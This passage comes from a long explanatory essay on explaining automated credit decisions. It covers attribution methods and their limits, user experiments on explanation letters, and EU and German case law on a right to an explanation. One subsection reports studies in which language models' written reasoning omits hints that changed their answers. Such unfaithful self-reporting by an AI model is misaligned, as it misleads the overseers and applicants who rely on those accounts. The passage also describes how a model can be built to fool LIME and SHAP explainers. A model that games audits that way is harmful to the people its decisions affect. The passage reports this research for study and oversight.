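Tool A is better on sufficiency, because missed payments alone produce 6 points and high balances alone produce 2. Tool B is better on comprehensiveness, because Elena would still have 9 points without the missed payments but only 7 without the high balances. Either tool can score better on infidelity, depending on which changes the evaluator makes.

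Which explanation is more useful to Elena depends on the cut-off. If the lender refuses everyone with 8 points or more, B's is more useful, because paying down her balances would get her the loan and clearing the missed payments would not. If it refuses everyone with 5 or more, neither change would be enough, but A's is more useful because her missed payments alone would have led to a refusal.

FinRegLab's tests differ in a similar way. The neighbor test roughly checks whether the named factors are enough to produce a refusal, and the perturbation test measures how much the model's estimate depends on them. This difference may be part of why the two tests ranked LIME and SHAP differently on the logistic regression.

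Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in a common form and found that they differ in which comparisons the evaluator makes, what counts as a good result for each, and how the evaluator combines the results. They conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement because it doesn't specify what an explanation claims. The setting has to determine that, through the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves.

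This seems right for the measures they consider, but their framework includes only measures that compare a model's outputs on different inputs. The common standard they find therefore partly reflects which measures they included. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal calculation would reject all eight measures, and Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that people could hold this view.

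In *Explainable AI Needs Formalization*, Haufe and colleagues (2026) want researchers to define the problem mathematically before designing a method to solve it. This is less of a rival view than it may appear, because Elena's case also becomes easy once somebody specifies whether the lender is claiming that a factor was enough or that it was needed. Deciding who chooses the definition is harder. A mathematician can state both claims precisely, but American law doesn't specify which one a lender makes when it gives a principal reason.

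### What attributions cannot reveal

Some researchers have proved limits that better software could not remove. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the reference group's average score. It is linear if, in a model where factors don't interact, each factor gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties.

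They proved that such attributions may give no information about what would happen if one factor changed a little. Suppose a model uses only utilization, Ruth's risk score is 4, and the average is 3. Completeness then requires the attribution to be 1. The risk score could be either rising or falling with utilization around Ruth's 60%, as long as other people's scores keep the average at 3. The attribution is 1 in both cases, so Ruth can't tell from it whether lowering her utilization would lower her risk score.

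The general theorem says that for any rule someone might use to infer the model's behavior from an attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The rule has a guaranteed minimum chance of being right about each of two possible behaviors, such as a model's score rising or falling. If it is right at least 80% of the time about every model whose score rises, it can't guarantee being right more than 20% of the time about models whose score falls, and random guessing can match both guarantees.

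The proof assumes that the factor varies continuously, that the reference group includes people some distance from the applicant, and that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near her and another way elsewhere. Neural networks usually meet the last condition, while linear models don't. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on real data and found that SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting whether raising or lowering a factor would increase the score. LIME could do better on simple tables of data. They recommend answering a person's exact question by running the model many times on altered data.

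This is compatible with SHAP's good results in the FinRegLab study, where the researchers already knew which direction was favorable and used SHAP only to choose the factors. With the constrained models that many lenders use, an applicant also knows which way to move without any attribution. But she can't tell from an attribution whether a small step would help, because the model's output might be flat near her current values and change only much further away.

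*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, and the Lean proof checker has verified the proof. When factors are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models and put every pair of factors in order. If one good model relies more on card balances and another relies more on utilization, a ranking faithful to both must change between them or leave the two factors unranked. The theorem assumes that such pairs of models exist. For a credit notice, stability is the easiest of the three properties to give up, because the lender has to explain the model it used. The applicant may still be puzzled when the reasons she is given change after the lender retrains the model.

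### When the explainer and the applicant want different things

So far the lender has been choosing among tools in good faith. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that the law often requires explanations where the two sides have opposed interests, and that post-hoc explanations don't work there. A complex model has many defensible explanations, so the company can choose the one that is hardest to contest.

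The argument assumes that the company chooses the method and the reference point, and that nobody outside can show that its choice is wrong. It is weaker when a refused applicant wants advice, because the lender would often be glad to have her as a customer later. It is also weaker if a regulator can run the model. An examiner who used FinRegLab's tests would catch a lender whose reasons were no better than random factors. But the four best SHAP tools would all pass on the complex models, and any two of them share fewer than half their reasons on average. A lender could run all four and send the list least likely to cause trouble. To prevent this, as with cherry-picked counterfactuals, the regulator would have to fix the tool and its settings in advance.

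A company can also build its model to make the tool give a false explanation. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how to do this with LIME and SHAP, which both run the model on artificial data. Many of the invented applicants in that data don't resemble real people, so a program can learn to recognize them. The company can then apply a discriminatory rule to real applicants and a harmless one to invented applicants, and the tool will describe the harmless rule. This requires deliberate fraud, which is much rarer than choosing convenient settings. An auditor could look for it by checking the model's decisions on real applications.

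### When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model that assesses an application can write out its reasons in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a list of attributions. These reasons still need checking, because they may be plausible but leave out what changed the model's answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The pattern pushed the models toward A on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned it.

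Later models write out long reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can still leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Companies have since replaced both models, so these rates can't be applied to a system a bank might use now.

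A bank could easily run the same experiment by changing one item in an application, such as the applicant's neighborhood, and running the model again. If the decision changes and the written reasons never mention the neighborhood, they have left out a factor that affected the decision. The bank would have to repeat each run several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same application. The bank would also find only the omissions it tested for.

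## A British experiment on whether borrowers can use explanations

A lender can check whether its explanations are faithful without involving borrowers, but finding out whether borrowers can use them requires showing the explanations to people and seeing what they do. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published an experiment of this kind on February 24, 2025. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested whether 8,860 British adults could tell when a credit decision was wrong, and found that the people who learned the most about the model's reasoning did worst.

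### Five decisions and four letters

The researchers recruited participants online and paid them for each correct answer. Each participant judged five invented credit card applications as if they were the applicant. For each one, they saw the applicant's true details, then a letter with the lender's decision and an explanation, and chose whether to accept or challenge the decision. The researchers had warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes.

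The researchers built a small decision tree from real credit files to predict who would miss a payment in the next 12 months, and based the five decisions on it. One was a correct approval and one a correct refusal. The other three were refusals that the researchers counted as wrong:

- The lender's data showed that a debt collector had opened an account against the applicant, but the applicant's true details showed none.
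- The applicant did have one debt collection account, and the model refused on that factor alone. It ignored an income of £180,000, a clean payment record and card utilization of 11%.
- The applicant had one late payment, had paid off only 2% of their credit and was using 80% of their limit. The model ignored an income of £280,000.

Each participant received one of four kinds of letter, which the researchers assigned at random:

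- The data letter listed all six items the lender held, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. It did not explain which ones the model had used.
- The factor letter listed only the factors the model had used, how important each was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application.
- The combined letter added the sources and averages to the factor letter.
- The rule letter added the exact rule to the combined letter, such as rejecting anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts.

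The table gives the percentage for the data letter, and the difference from it in percentage points for the others.

| | Data letter | Factor letter | Combined letter | Rule letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
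| Refusal based on one factor alone | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Knew which change would help most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Knew how the lender used the model | 46% | −5 | −1 | −12 |
| Thought they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

### Spotting the errors

The factor letter helped people catch the wrong data more than the 2-point gain suggests. People who challenged a decision also had to pick a reason from a list, and the letter warned that the lender would reconsider only for a valid one. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), 69% of challengers with the data letter correctly chose wrong data as their reason, compared with 80% of those with the factor letter. So nearly two thirds of everyone with the data letter both challenged the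 refusal and gave the right reason, compared with about three quarters of those with the factor letter. In this case, the factor letter had only one row, and it contained the mistake.

The same letter made people worse at catching the other two errors. This is odd for the refusal based on one factor, because the factor letter showed that the model had used only one. Adding the rule lowered correct judgments further, by 12 points for that refusal and by 5 points for the one that ignored income, compared with the combined letter. Yet the rule letter was the most faithful of the four, since it gave the rule that the decision tree had applied.

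Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons for this pattern. A simple mistake may be easier to see when there is less to read, which fits an earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. And people who know the model's rule may check whether the lender followed it instead of asking whether it is a good rule. The experiment wasn't designed to test either idea, but the second explains the harm the rule did well.

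The letters that made people worse at judging refusals made them better at identifying the change most likely to get a refused applicant approved, which is what someone seeking recourse needs to know. When the researchers asked for that change, 67% of people with the data letter chose fewer debt collection accounts, compared with about 85% of the others. So the factor letter seems to help a borrower who accepts the lender's rule or whose data are wrong, but to hinder one who ought to object to the rule itself.

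Participants had a poor understanding of a more basic point, the model's role in the decision. Every letter explained that the model only helped staff find risky applications and could not reject anyone by itself, but fewer than half of the participants picked the matching description afterward. The share was lowest for the rule letter, at about 34%, possibly because the rule ended with an instruction to reject the application, which sounds automatic.

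People with the three more detailed letters also felt more confident, though they made more mistakes. Confidence and mistakes could both rise because the question was how confident people would feel about disagreeing with a decision "if you thought it was wrong", and someone can be ready to object to a bad decision but still fail to notice one. The answers about having enough information are more worrying for a lender that relies on customer surveys, because the rule letter scored highest on that question and lowest on judgment.

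### Invented applicants and planted errors

The experiment assigned many participants at random, so the differences between letters are reliable for this task. It is less clear what the task measured. One refusal relied on wrong data, which is an objective mistake. The other two were wrong only because they did not match the researchers' predictions about fictional applicants. About half the people with the data letter accepted the refusal of someone who had a large income but also a late payment and a nearly full card, and a cautious lender might well agree with them. Belton and colleagues acknowledge that real lenders set their own criteria, and that the risk of missed payments is probably only one of them.

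The correct refusal was also too easy to recognize. That applicant had four debt collection accounts, card utilization of 96% and an income of about £21,000, so nearly everyone accepted the decision whichever letter they had. It is therefore unclear whether the detailed letters made people worse at telling good refusals from bad ones or only less willing to challenge a doubtful refusal. Including a sound refusal of an applicant who looked fairly good would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

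Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show that any of the letters was better than none. All the participants also saw the applicant's true details, including income, so they didn't need an explanation to object when someone earning £180,000 was refused. They did need the letter to find the wrong data, and at least 92% caught that mistake with each version. This supports Huang and Grote's proposal that lenders show people their records, though a real borrower has to remember the correct details or look them up.

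Three of the five decisions contained errors, presumably a far higher share than a borrower would meet in practice, and participants judged all five in one sitting with only small payments at stake. Someone refused a real loan would have more reason to read the letter closely and could ask a friend or an adviser about it, but she might also be upset or assume that objecting was useless. It is hard to guess whether these differences would widen or narrow the gaps in results between the letters.

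Larger stakes can change how people use explanations, at least when they are lending. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan had participants act as loan officers for real $10,000 loans. When explanations showed that the model penalized women or people who were not white, participants more often overrode its profit-maximizing recommendation. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the model's predictions and avoided the explanations. The effect faded when the explanations looked purely financial or the borrowers' demographic details were hidden. Because participants acted as lenders, the experiment doesn't show how applicants would behave.

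### Counterfactuals and lists of reasons

The FCA's letters did not include a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) compared counterfactuals with ranked lists of reasons, using internships instead of loans. It cites a survey of more than 100 methods for generating counterfactuals, which found that researchers had tested only 21% of them on people.

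Participants played career counselors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had zero to five stars in four skills, and the participant could choose up to four courses, each worth one star, over three semesters. The goal was to get the student accepted as soon as possible, because the student was struggling to pay rent. A counterfactual explanation gave one set of star ratings that would have succeeded. Another explanation ranked the three most important skills.

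The model that accepted or rejected students had no information about the course schedule. For some students, the researchers arranged the schedule so that the courses in the counterfactual would take all three semesters, although another combination would have worked in two. This tests Barocas and colleagues' warning that a lender doesn't know what else matters in an applicant's life.

In the first experiment, with 100 people, the two kinds of explanation led to acceptance about equally often, 78.5% for counterfactuals and 77.2% for lists. When the schedule conflicted with the counterfactual, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with the counterfactual and 2.47 with the list. Most participants given the counterfactual followed it, while those given a list were more willing to skip a skill whose courses came too late. Without a conflict, plans were slightly faster with the counterfactual,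 at 2.00 semesters against 2.08. Of all participants, 74% preferred counterfactuals, mainly because they were specific.

The researchers then tried to improve on the list. Bars showing how much each skill counted did not raise the acceptance rate, and they made successful plans slightly slower when the schedule caused a conflict. Two counterfactuals worked better than one might expect from the first experiment:

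| 102 participants | Two counterfactuals | List of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Applications accepted | 88.1% | 72.3% |
| Semesters, both counterfactuals slow | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| Semesters, one of them slow | 2.13 | 2.34 |
| Semesters, neither slow | 2.00 | 2.01 |

Upadhyay and colleagues give most weight to the cases where the schedule caused a conflict, since no model can include everything about a person's circumstances. That is reasonable, but the semester averages leave out failed applications. A student who badly needs the internship might prefer to get it later if that improved her chances. Offering her two counterfactuals looks like a good choice, especially if at least one fits her circumstances.

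The result also supports American credit notices less than it first appears to, because the experiment's list ranked skills by their weight in the model, or how much one more star would help. A credit notice is usually based on shortfalls instead, so Daniel's could begin with his length of credit history. A list of the factors most worth improving might have helped him as much as the experiment's lists helped the students, but the law doesn't require one.

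### What legal experts made of the usual tools

Lawyers who specialize in automated decisions had trouble with explanations too. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked GDPR experts to judge explanations of credit refusals as if they were a bank's legal consultants. The researchers contacted about thirty people, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews.

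The experts saw charts of SHAP attributions for the whole model and for the individual refusal. Some also saw counterfactuals from the tool DiCE, or the output of LORE, which gives the rule behind a decision and a rule that would have reversed it. They generally found the explanations hard to understand and not informative enough. One called a SHAP chart "too difficult for me". The chart of the whole model was the least useful because it contained nothing about the customer. A small majority thought the counterfactuals would let someone contest a decision, but most did not think anyone could use them to check whether the decision was lawful or fair. One expert thought a counterfactual "seems great to make a customer happy" but could not see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination.

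The experts suggested adding plain text to the charts, combining information about the model with information about the individual, and giving reasons that justify the decision. Some wanted layered explanations that let readers ask for more detail. The FCA's results are a reason to test these additions before adopting them, since its combined letter did no better than the factor letter, and the rule made matters worse. But the FCA did not test a justification, such as an argument for why one debt collection account should outweigh a high income. That might give people something to disagree with, which the rule alone apparently did not.

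Nine experts can't establish what the GDPR requires, and only four of them judged LORE. They were also guessing when they said an average customer would not understand the explanations. Their own difficulty is better evidence, because a chart that confuses a specialist will probably confuse a borrower too. Their answers did not differ noticeably between correct and incorrect refusals. The study therefore shows how suitable the explanations seemed to lawyers, but not whether they helped anyone find a mistake.

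### Choosing a test of usefulness

Asking people what they think of an explanation is much easier than measuring what they can do with it. For *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people rated counterfactuals on qualities such as how satisfying they were. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) asked people which of two pieces of feedback was more useful to a bank customer. In one example, the shorter version said that the bank would still have refused a woman if she had asked for $1,397 instead of $14,318. The longer version added that this was because she was 57. That addition could be very useful to someone who suspects age discrimination, but it would not help her get a loan from that bank. We can't tell from people's choices which use they had in mind.

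Ratings are useful because people may ignore a letter they dislike. But they can't replace a test of performance. The FCA's participants were most satisfied with the information in the letter that helped them least, and three quarters of the career counselors preferred explanations that could set their students back a semester. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) scores language models' explanations of denied requests separately for whether the reasons are true and whether acting on them would reverse the denial.

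British lenders already have some duty to run tests of this kind. The FCA's rules on consumer understanding require firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications support good outcomes for customers. Belton and colleagues note, however, that the rules don't directly address explanations of AI. A lender would still have to decide which outcome to test, and if it decided after seeing the results, it could pick a test that its letter passes. The rule letter, for example, would pass a test of whether customers can say how to improve their chances, but fail a test of whether they can spot an unreasonable refusal.

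## The European Court's ruling in Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. Her attempt to find out why led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's leading judgment on what an explanation must contain. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) delivered it on February 27, 2025, and it identifies her only as CK.

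CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming that anything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret. It had told her a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that this information did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

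CK had won, but she received nothing. The agency sent no further information, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK took the city to Vienna's administrative court, which had to work out exactly what the agency owed her. It appointed an expert, who listed:

- the personal data about CK behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
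- the formula that produced her score;
- the value the agency gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's account. The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check, because the agency had shown CK a score that indicated very good credit. She had been refused on an assessment that rated her credit too poor for a payment of €10 a month. In 2022 the court asked the CJEU how much the agency had to tell her, whether she must be able to verify it, and what should happen when a company claims secrecy.

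### Whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation

Several parts of the GDPR deal with automated decisions:

| Provision | What it says |
|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | A company that obtains someone's data, from her or from elsewhere, must tell her about automated decisions and give "meaningful information about the logic involved" |
| Article 15 | It must give her the same information if she asks, along with a copy of her data |
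| Article 22 | Nobody should be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that seriously affects them, unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or they consent. Where a contract or consent is the ground, they can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision |
| Recital 71 | People should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" |

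Lawyers disagreed for years about whether these provisions entitle people to an explanation of a decision made about them. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi argued that they don't. Companies have to provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 before there is a decision to explain, so it can only describe the system in general. Article 22 doesn't list an explanation among its safeguards. Recital 71 mentions one, but recitals only help to interpret a law and aren't binding. The timing argument is weaker for Article 15, which has the same wording but lets people request the information after the decision.

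According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Selbst and Powles replied that this was the wrong question because the rights together require an explanation in practice. It is hard to see how CK could have contested the refusal without knowing the reasons for it.

Another difficulty was that credit agencies said they didn't decide anything. In Germany, according to Blasek (2025), the bank could not explain the score to consumers because it had not calculated it, while the agency gave only general information because, in its view, the bank had made the decision. In 2014 Germany's highest civil court also ruled, under an earlier data protection law, that the agency's formula, weights and choice of comparison groups were trade secrets, and that protecting them mattered more than the consumer's interest in transparency.

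The CJEU dealt with the first part of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a consumer because of a SCHUFA score, and the consumer wanted to know how the agency had calculated it. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that any harm came from the independent decisions of the companies that used its scores. The Court held instead that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the Court relied on the German court's finding that banks nearly always refused people whose scores were too low.

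After this judgment, agencies could owe people an explanation directly. But it left open what the explanation had to contain, so the Vienna court did not withdraw its questions to the CJEU.

### The Court's test

The CJEU began with the wording of Article 15, which varies between the EU's official languages. The Dutch version requires useful information about the logic, the Romanian requires relevant information and the Spanish requires significant information. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other. The Czech version uses a word for procedure in place of the English "logic", and the Polish uses a word for principles. The Court included both in its test, under which the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used the person's data to reach a specific result.

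The Court then reasoned that the information is meant to help people give their view of a decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation" both of how the mechanism works and of its result. That settles the dispute from 2017 largely in Selbst and Powles's favor, at least for decisions that Article 22 covers.

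The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. A company therefore can't just send a complex mathematical formula or describe every step of the process, and it can't excuse itself by saying that the process is complicated. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them.

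The Vienna expert's list fits this test badly. It might have let CK recalculate her score without helping her understand what had gone wrong. The Court objected to complex formulas, but it didn't forbid companies from disclosing formulas altogether. The formula for Ruth's original scorecard would probably be acceptable, since most people could follow it.

Under the judgment, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed, which Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, thinks might suit the ruling. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* gives the example of telling a customer that she would have got the phone contract with one fewer credit card. But a counterfactual may not be enough by itself, because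 the Court requires that CK understand which data the agency used, and a statement about credit cards would not tell her whether it had also used her address or her sex.

CK had a separate right under Article 15 to see her data and check that they were correct. Knowing which data the agency had used would narrow down what to check, but not always to the entries that mattered, because a company can use data that make no difference to the result.

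The Court considered that the good score the agency had shown CK might not have been the one behind the refusal. If it was not, the agency had to give her the profile it had made for the phone company, even if it had described the other score accurately. It also had to explain why the profile's result differed from the one it had obtained by "equal weighting".

### Trade secrets and checking the explanation

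Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed in each case. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, which would presumably include the list of scores that the expert wanted. Under the GDPR, secrecy should not lead a company to refuse all information.

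The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, but the Court gave people no way to test one themselves. The Vienna court had asked about this problem, since a company could send CK an account that was clear, concise and false. The Court's closest answer is the procedure for trade secrets, which lets an outsider examine the real calculation. But a company can avoid this procedure by sending a plausible explanation and never claiming secrecy. The authority has a general power to demand information from companies, but it would first need some reason to doubt the explanation. CK had such a reason only because the score she saw was so hard to reconcile with the refusal.

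### A score with 200 factors

The test is easy to apply to Ruth's two-factor scorecard. Suppose instead that a credit agency rates her for a phone contract by adding up points for 200 factors. She has 560 points, and the phone company requires 600. The average accepted customer has 680, which is 120 more than Ruth. All the figures are invented.

| What the agency could send | What Ruth would learn |
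|---|---|
| All 200 factors, with her points for each | Everything in the calculation, but probably at too great a length for the Court |
| The four largest shortfalls: 12, 10, 9 and 7 points | Only 38 of the 120 points. Making up all four would leave her at 598, still below the minimum |
| Shortfalls by group: address history 45, payment record 35, existing accounts 30, recent applications 10 | Where all 120 points went, but not which entries to check |
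| A change that would have got her the contract | One way to succeed, but not what else counted |

The second and third explanations would give Ruth quite different ideas of the refusal. In this example, the agency uses 30 factors for address history, and she loses 1.5 points on each. Each loss is far smaller than the four largest, but together they total 45 points, more than she loses on any other group. If she suspects that the agency is penalizing her neighborhood, the list of four would give her no sign of it.

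The fourth option leaves the agency even more choice. Suppose 20 of the factors could each give Ruth up to 14 more points. Any three of them would be enough, and there are 1,140 ways to choose three. The Court doesn't say which the agency should mention, or how many. It also doesn't say whom to compare her with, whereas the official commentary on the American rules at least describes two comparisons.

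A careful agency could send the group totals, the largest factors within each group and two or three changes that would have led to a different decision, and offer the full list on request. That would meet the Court's test about as well as any explanation could. But an agency that sent only the four factors could also argue that it met the test, and Ruth could not tell from its letter that her address had mattered.

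*Institutionalizing explainability in credit scoring* (Bauer, Franke and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same gaps in the law, which doesn't specify what counts as a sufficient explanation, how to verify its fidelity, or how to stop companies from framing it to suit themselves. The paper proposes a supervised intermediary between credit agencies and the public that would turn the behavior of secret models into standardized disclosures. The intermediary would still have to choose a reference point and a level of detail, but it could do so once for the whole industry and would have no stake in how any one refusal looked.

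### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had already raised similar questions in Dutch courts, seeking to learn how software assigned them rides and identified suspected fraud. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided mostly in their favor. It found that Uber's decisions to remove drivers from its platform were automated, because staff involvement was little more than symbolic. It also rejected the companies' argument that trade secrecy allowed them to withhold an explanation.

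To establish who had made the decision, the Amsterdam court and the CJEU in SCHUFA both asked how much the software's output had determined the result, even though the formal decision-makers were Uber's staff in the Amsterdam case and the banks in SCHUFA.

Legal opinion differed on what the explanation should contain. Górski reports that the Amsterdam court required companies to disclose only aggregate weights, meaning how much each factor counts across all decisions, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. In the SCHUFA case, the Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, had wanted companies to give both the general weights and the reasons for the particular result. The difference matters when, as in Górski's example, a model gives income half the weight overall but an applicant's credit history decides her case.

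*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an explanation of the specific result, so general weights alone are probably no longer enough. But a drivers' union that wants to challenge how a company allocates work would still learn more from the general weights than from an explanation of why one driver missed one ride.

### Who can demand an explanation

Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers that it would now expect a high standard of explanation. It said that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough and that the answer had to concern the individual's own case. It warned that it could fine companies that failed to comply.

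LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a ruling by a regional court in Bavaria, Germany, required a credit agency to explain which data had affected a person's score, how, and with what weight. The agency could not refuse by citing trade secrecy. The court would also presume that a score had strongly influenced a company's decision if the company had paid the agency for it, unless someone proved otherwise.

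An explanation doesn't make an automated decision lawful. In a case about an energy contract, published by the privacy group noyb (2025), the Austrian authority found that an agency had broken Article 22 by automatically calculating and passing on a risk score. It also gave the agency four weeks to explain the score. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, reads the article as a qualified prohibition, so a company that meets none of the exceptions shouldn't make the decision at all, however well it explains it.

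The highest courts have since focused on who is entitled to an explanation. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered the case of a customer whose score was looked up by a mail-order company in 2019. The company could automatically refuse to let people pay by invoice or in installments if their scores were too low. A lower court had ruled that this possibility was enough and ordered the agency to explain the score. In June 2026 the supreme court overturned that ruling because nobody had established that the company had actually made a decision about this customer. Evidence that companies generally buy and rely on such scores was not enough to prove it.

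The Austrian ruling is compatible with the Bayreuth presumption, which concerns how much a decision relied on a score, not whether there was a decision. But the ruling can leave people in a difficult position, because an online shop may simply not display the option to pay by invoice, and a customer may never learn that it refused her anything. In the United States, a lender must notify applicants it refuses.

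Germany's highest civil court took up the issue on October 21, 2026. It set aside four judgments involving SCHUFA by the appeal court in Dresden, which must now rehear the cases, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, reports that people can demand details of the calculation if a company's decision about a contract depended substantially on the score. That article's headline called the ruling a victory for the data collectors, while *Schufa-Score vor Gericht* reported that the court had strengthened consumers' position. Both descriptions are defensible, because the court confirmed that people can have a right to more detail, but someone merely curious about her score may not be able to use it, and a refused applicant may need evidence of how the company reached its decision.

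The CJEU may give more guidance. Kellner and Legath (2025), in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, discuss a further request for the court to interpret Article 22 in a credit-scoring case.

### SCHUFA's simpler score and the proposal to change Article 22

In March 2026, SCHUFA announced a new score that uses 12 criteria instead of about 100, and said that consumers would be able to follow the calculation. An interpretable score avoids most of the difficulties in the example with 200 factors. In September, however, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA was still running other models alongside the new one, including a separate score for mortgages (Hesse, *Neuer Schufa-Score*, 2026). SCHUFA denied that it was hiding anything (dpa-AFX, *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*, 2026).

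Offering several scores isn't necessarily deceptive, since the risks of a mortgage differ from those of a phone contract. But a consumer could find herself in CK's position if she studied the 12 criteria, saw a good score and was then refused a mortgage because of a score from a different model. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, SCHUFA would have to explain the score the bank had relied on, so explaining the simple score would be enough only if the bank had used it.

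The European Commission has proposed simplifying Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. In December 2025 the Datenschutzbehörde expected the European Parliament and the member states to negotiate for at least two to three years, because the package went well beyond technical adjustments. The result could matter a good deal for explanations, since the CJEU's test applies to decisions that Article 22 covers. The EU is also adding a separate duty for lenders, who must clearly explain automated assessments of creditworthiness under the revised Consumer Credit Directive (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026).

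### Whether people are owed legal reasons

Górski argues that "explanation" should include legal justification, and he bases much of this argument on this directive. It applies whenever an assessment involves automated processing, so an applicant doesn't have to show that a computer decided alone. He also thinks it replaces the AI Act's right to an explanation in credit cases. The directive requires lenders to explain the logic, significance and effects of the processing. Górski takes this to mean that a person at the lender must connect the technical description to the applicant's situation.

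Górski compares the lender with a judge. A judgment has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that leads from them to the result. Nobody expects it to report which neurons fired in the judge's brain or what mood the judge was in. A Polish judge who consults an expert can't justify the ruling just by saying the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank shouldn't be able to do this with a credit agency's score either. He adds that lawyers in earlier studies found the output of the usual explanation tools alien to the way they work.

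Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue similarly in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that explanations should justify what a system does, in a form that people can challenge. The CJEU's reasoning gives both papers some support, because it ties the explanation to the right to contest a decision. Ruth can't dispute the explanation "your utilization took off 120 points", because it's true, but she could dispute a claim that people who use 60% of their credit default so often that the bank is right to refuse them.

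But the comparison with a judge is limited, because private lenders have much more freedom to refuse. A court's reasons must be good enough in law to support its ruling, and a higher court can overturn the ruling if they aren't. A bank could write that the law requires it to check whether applicants can repay, and that it concluded Ruth could not. This would be a legal justification of sorts, but she would learn less from it than from an American credit notice. Górski's proposal would need to specify which reasons the bank must defend. The European guidelines he cites are a start, since under them companies should say why they consider each category of data pertinent.

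Górski also accepts that a judge's stated reasons may differ from what actually moved the judge, such as intuition or personal bias. Similarly, a bank that had deducted points for Ruth's age could give a persuasive justification based on her card balances and leave her age out. The CJEU's test, however, requires an account of what the bank "actually applied". Górski's broad reading would give Ruth both the technical explanation and the legal reasons, which seems better than either alone.

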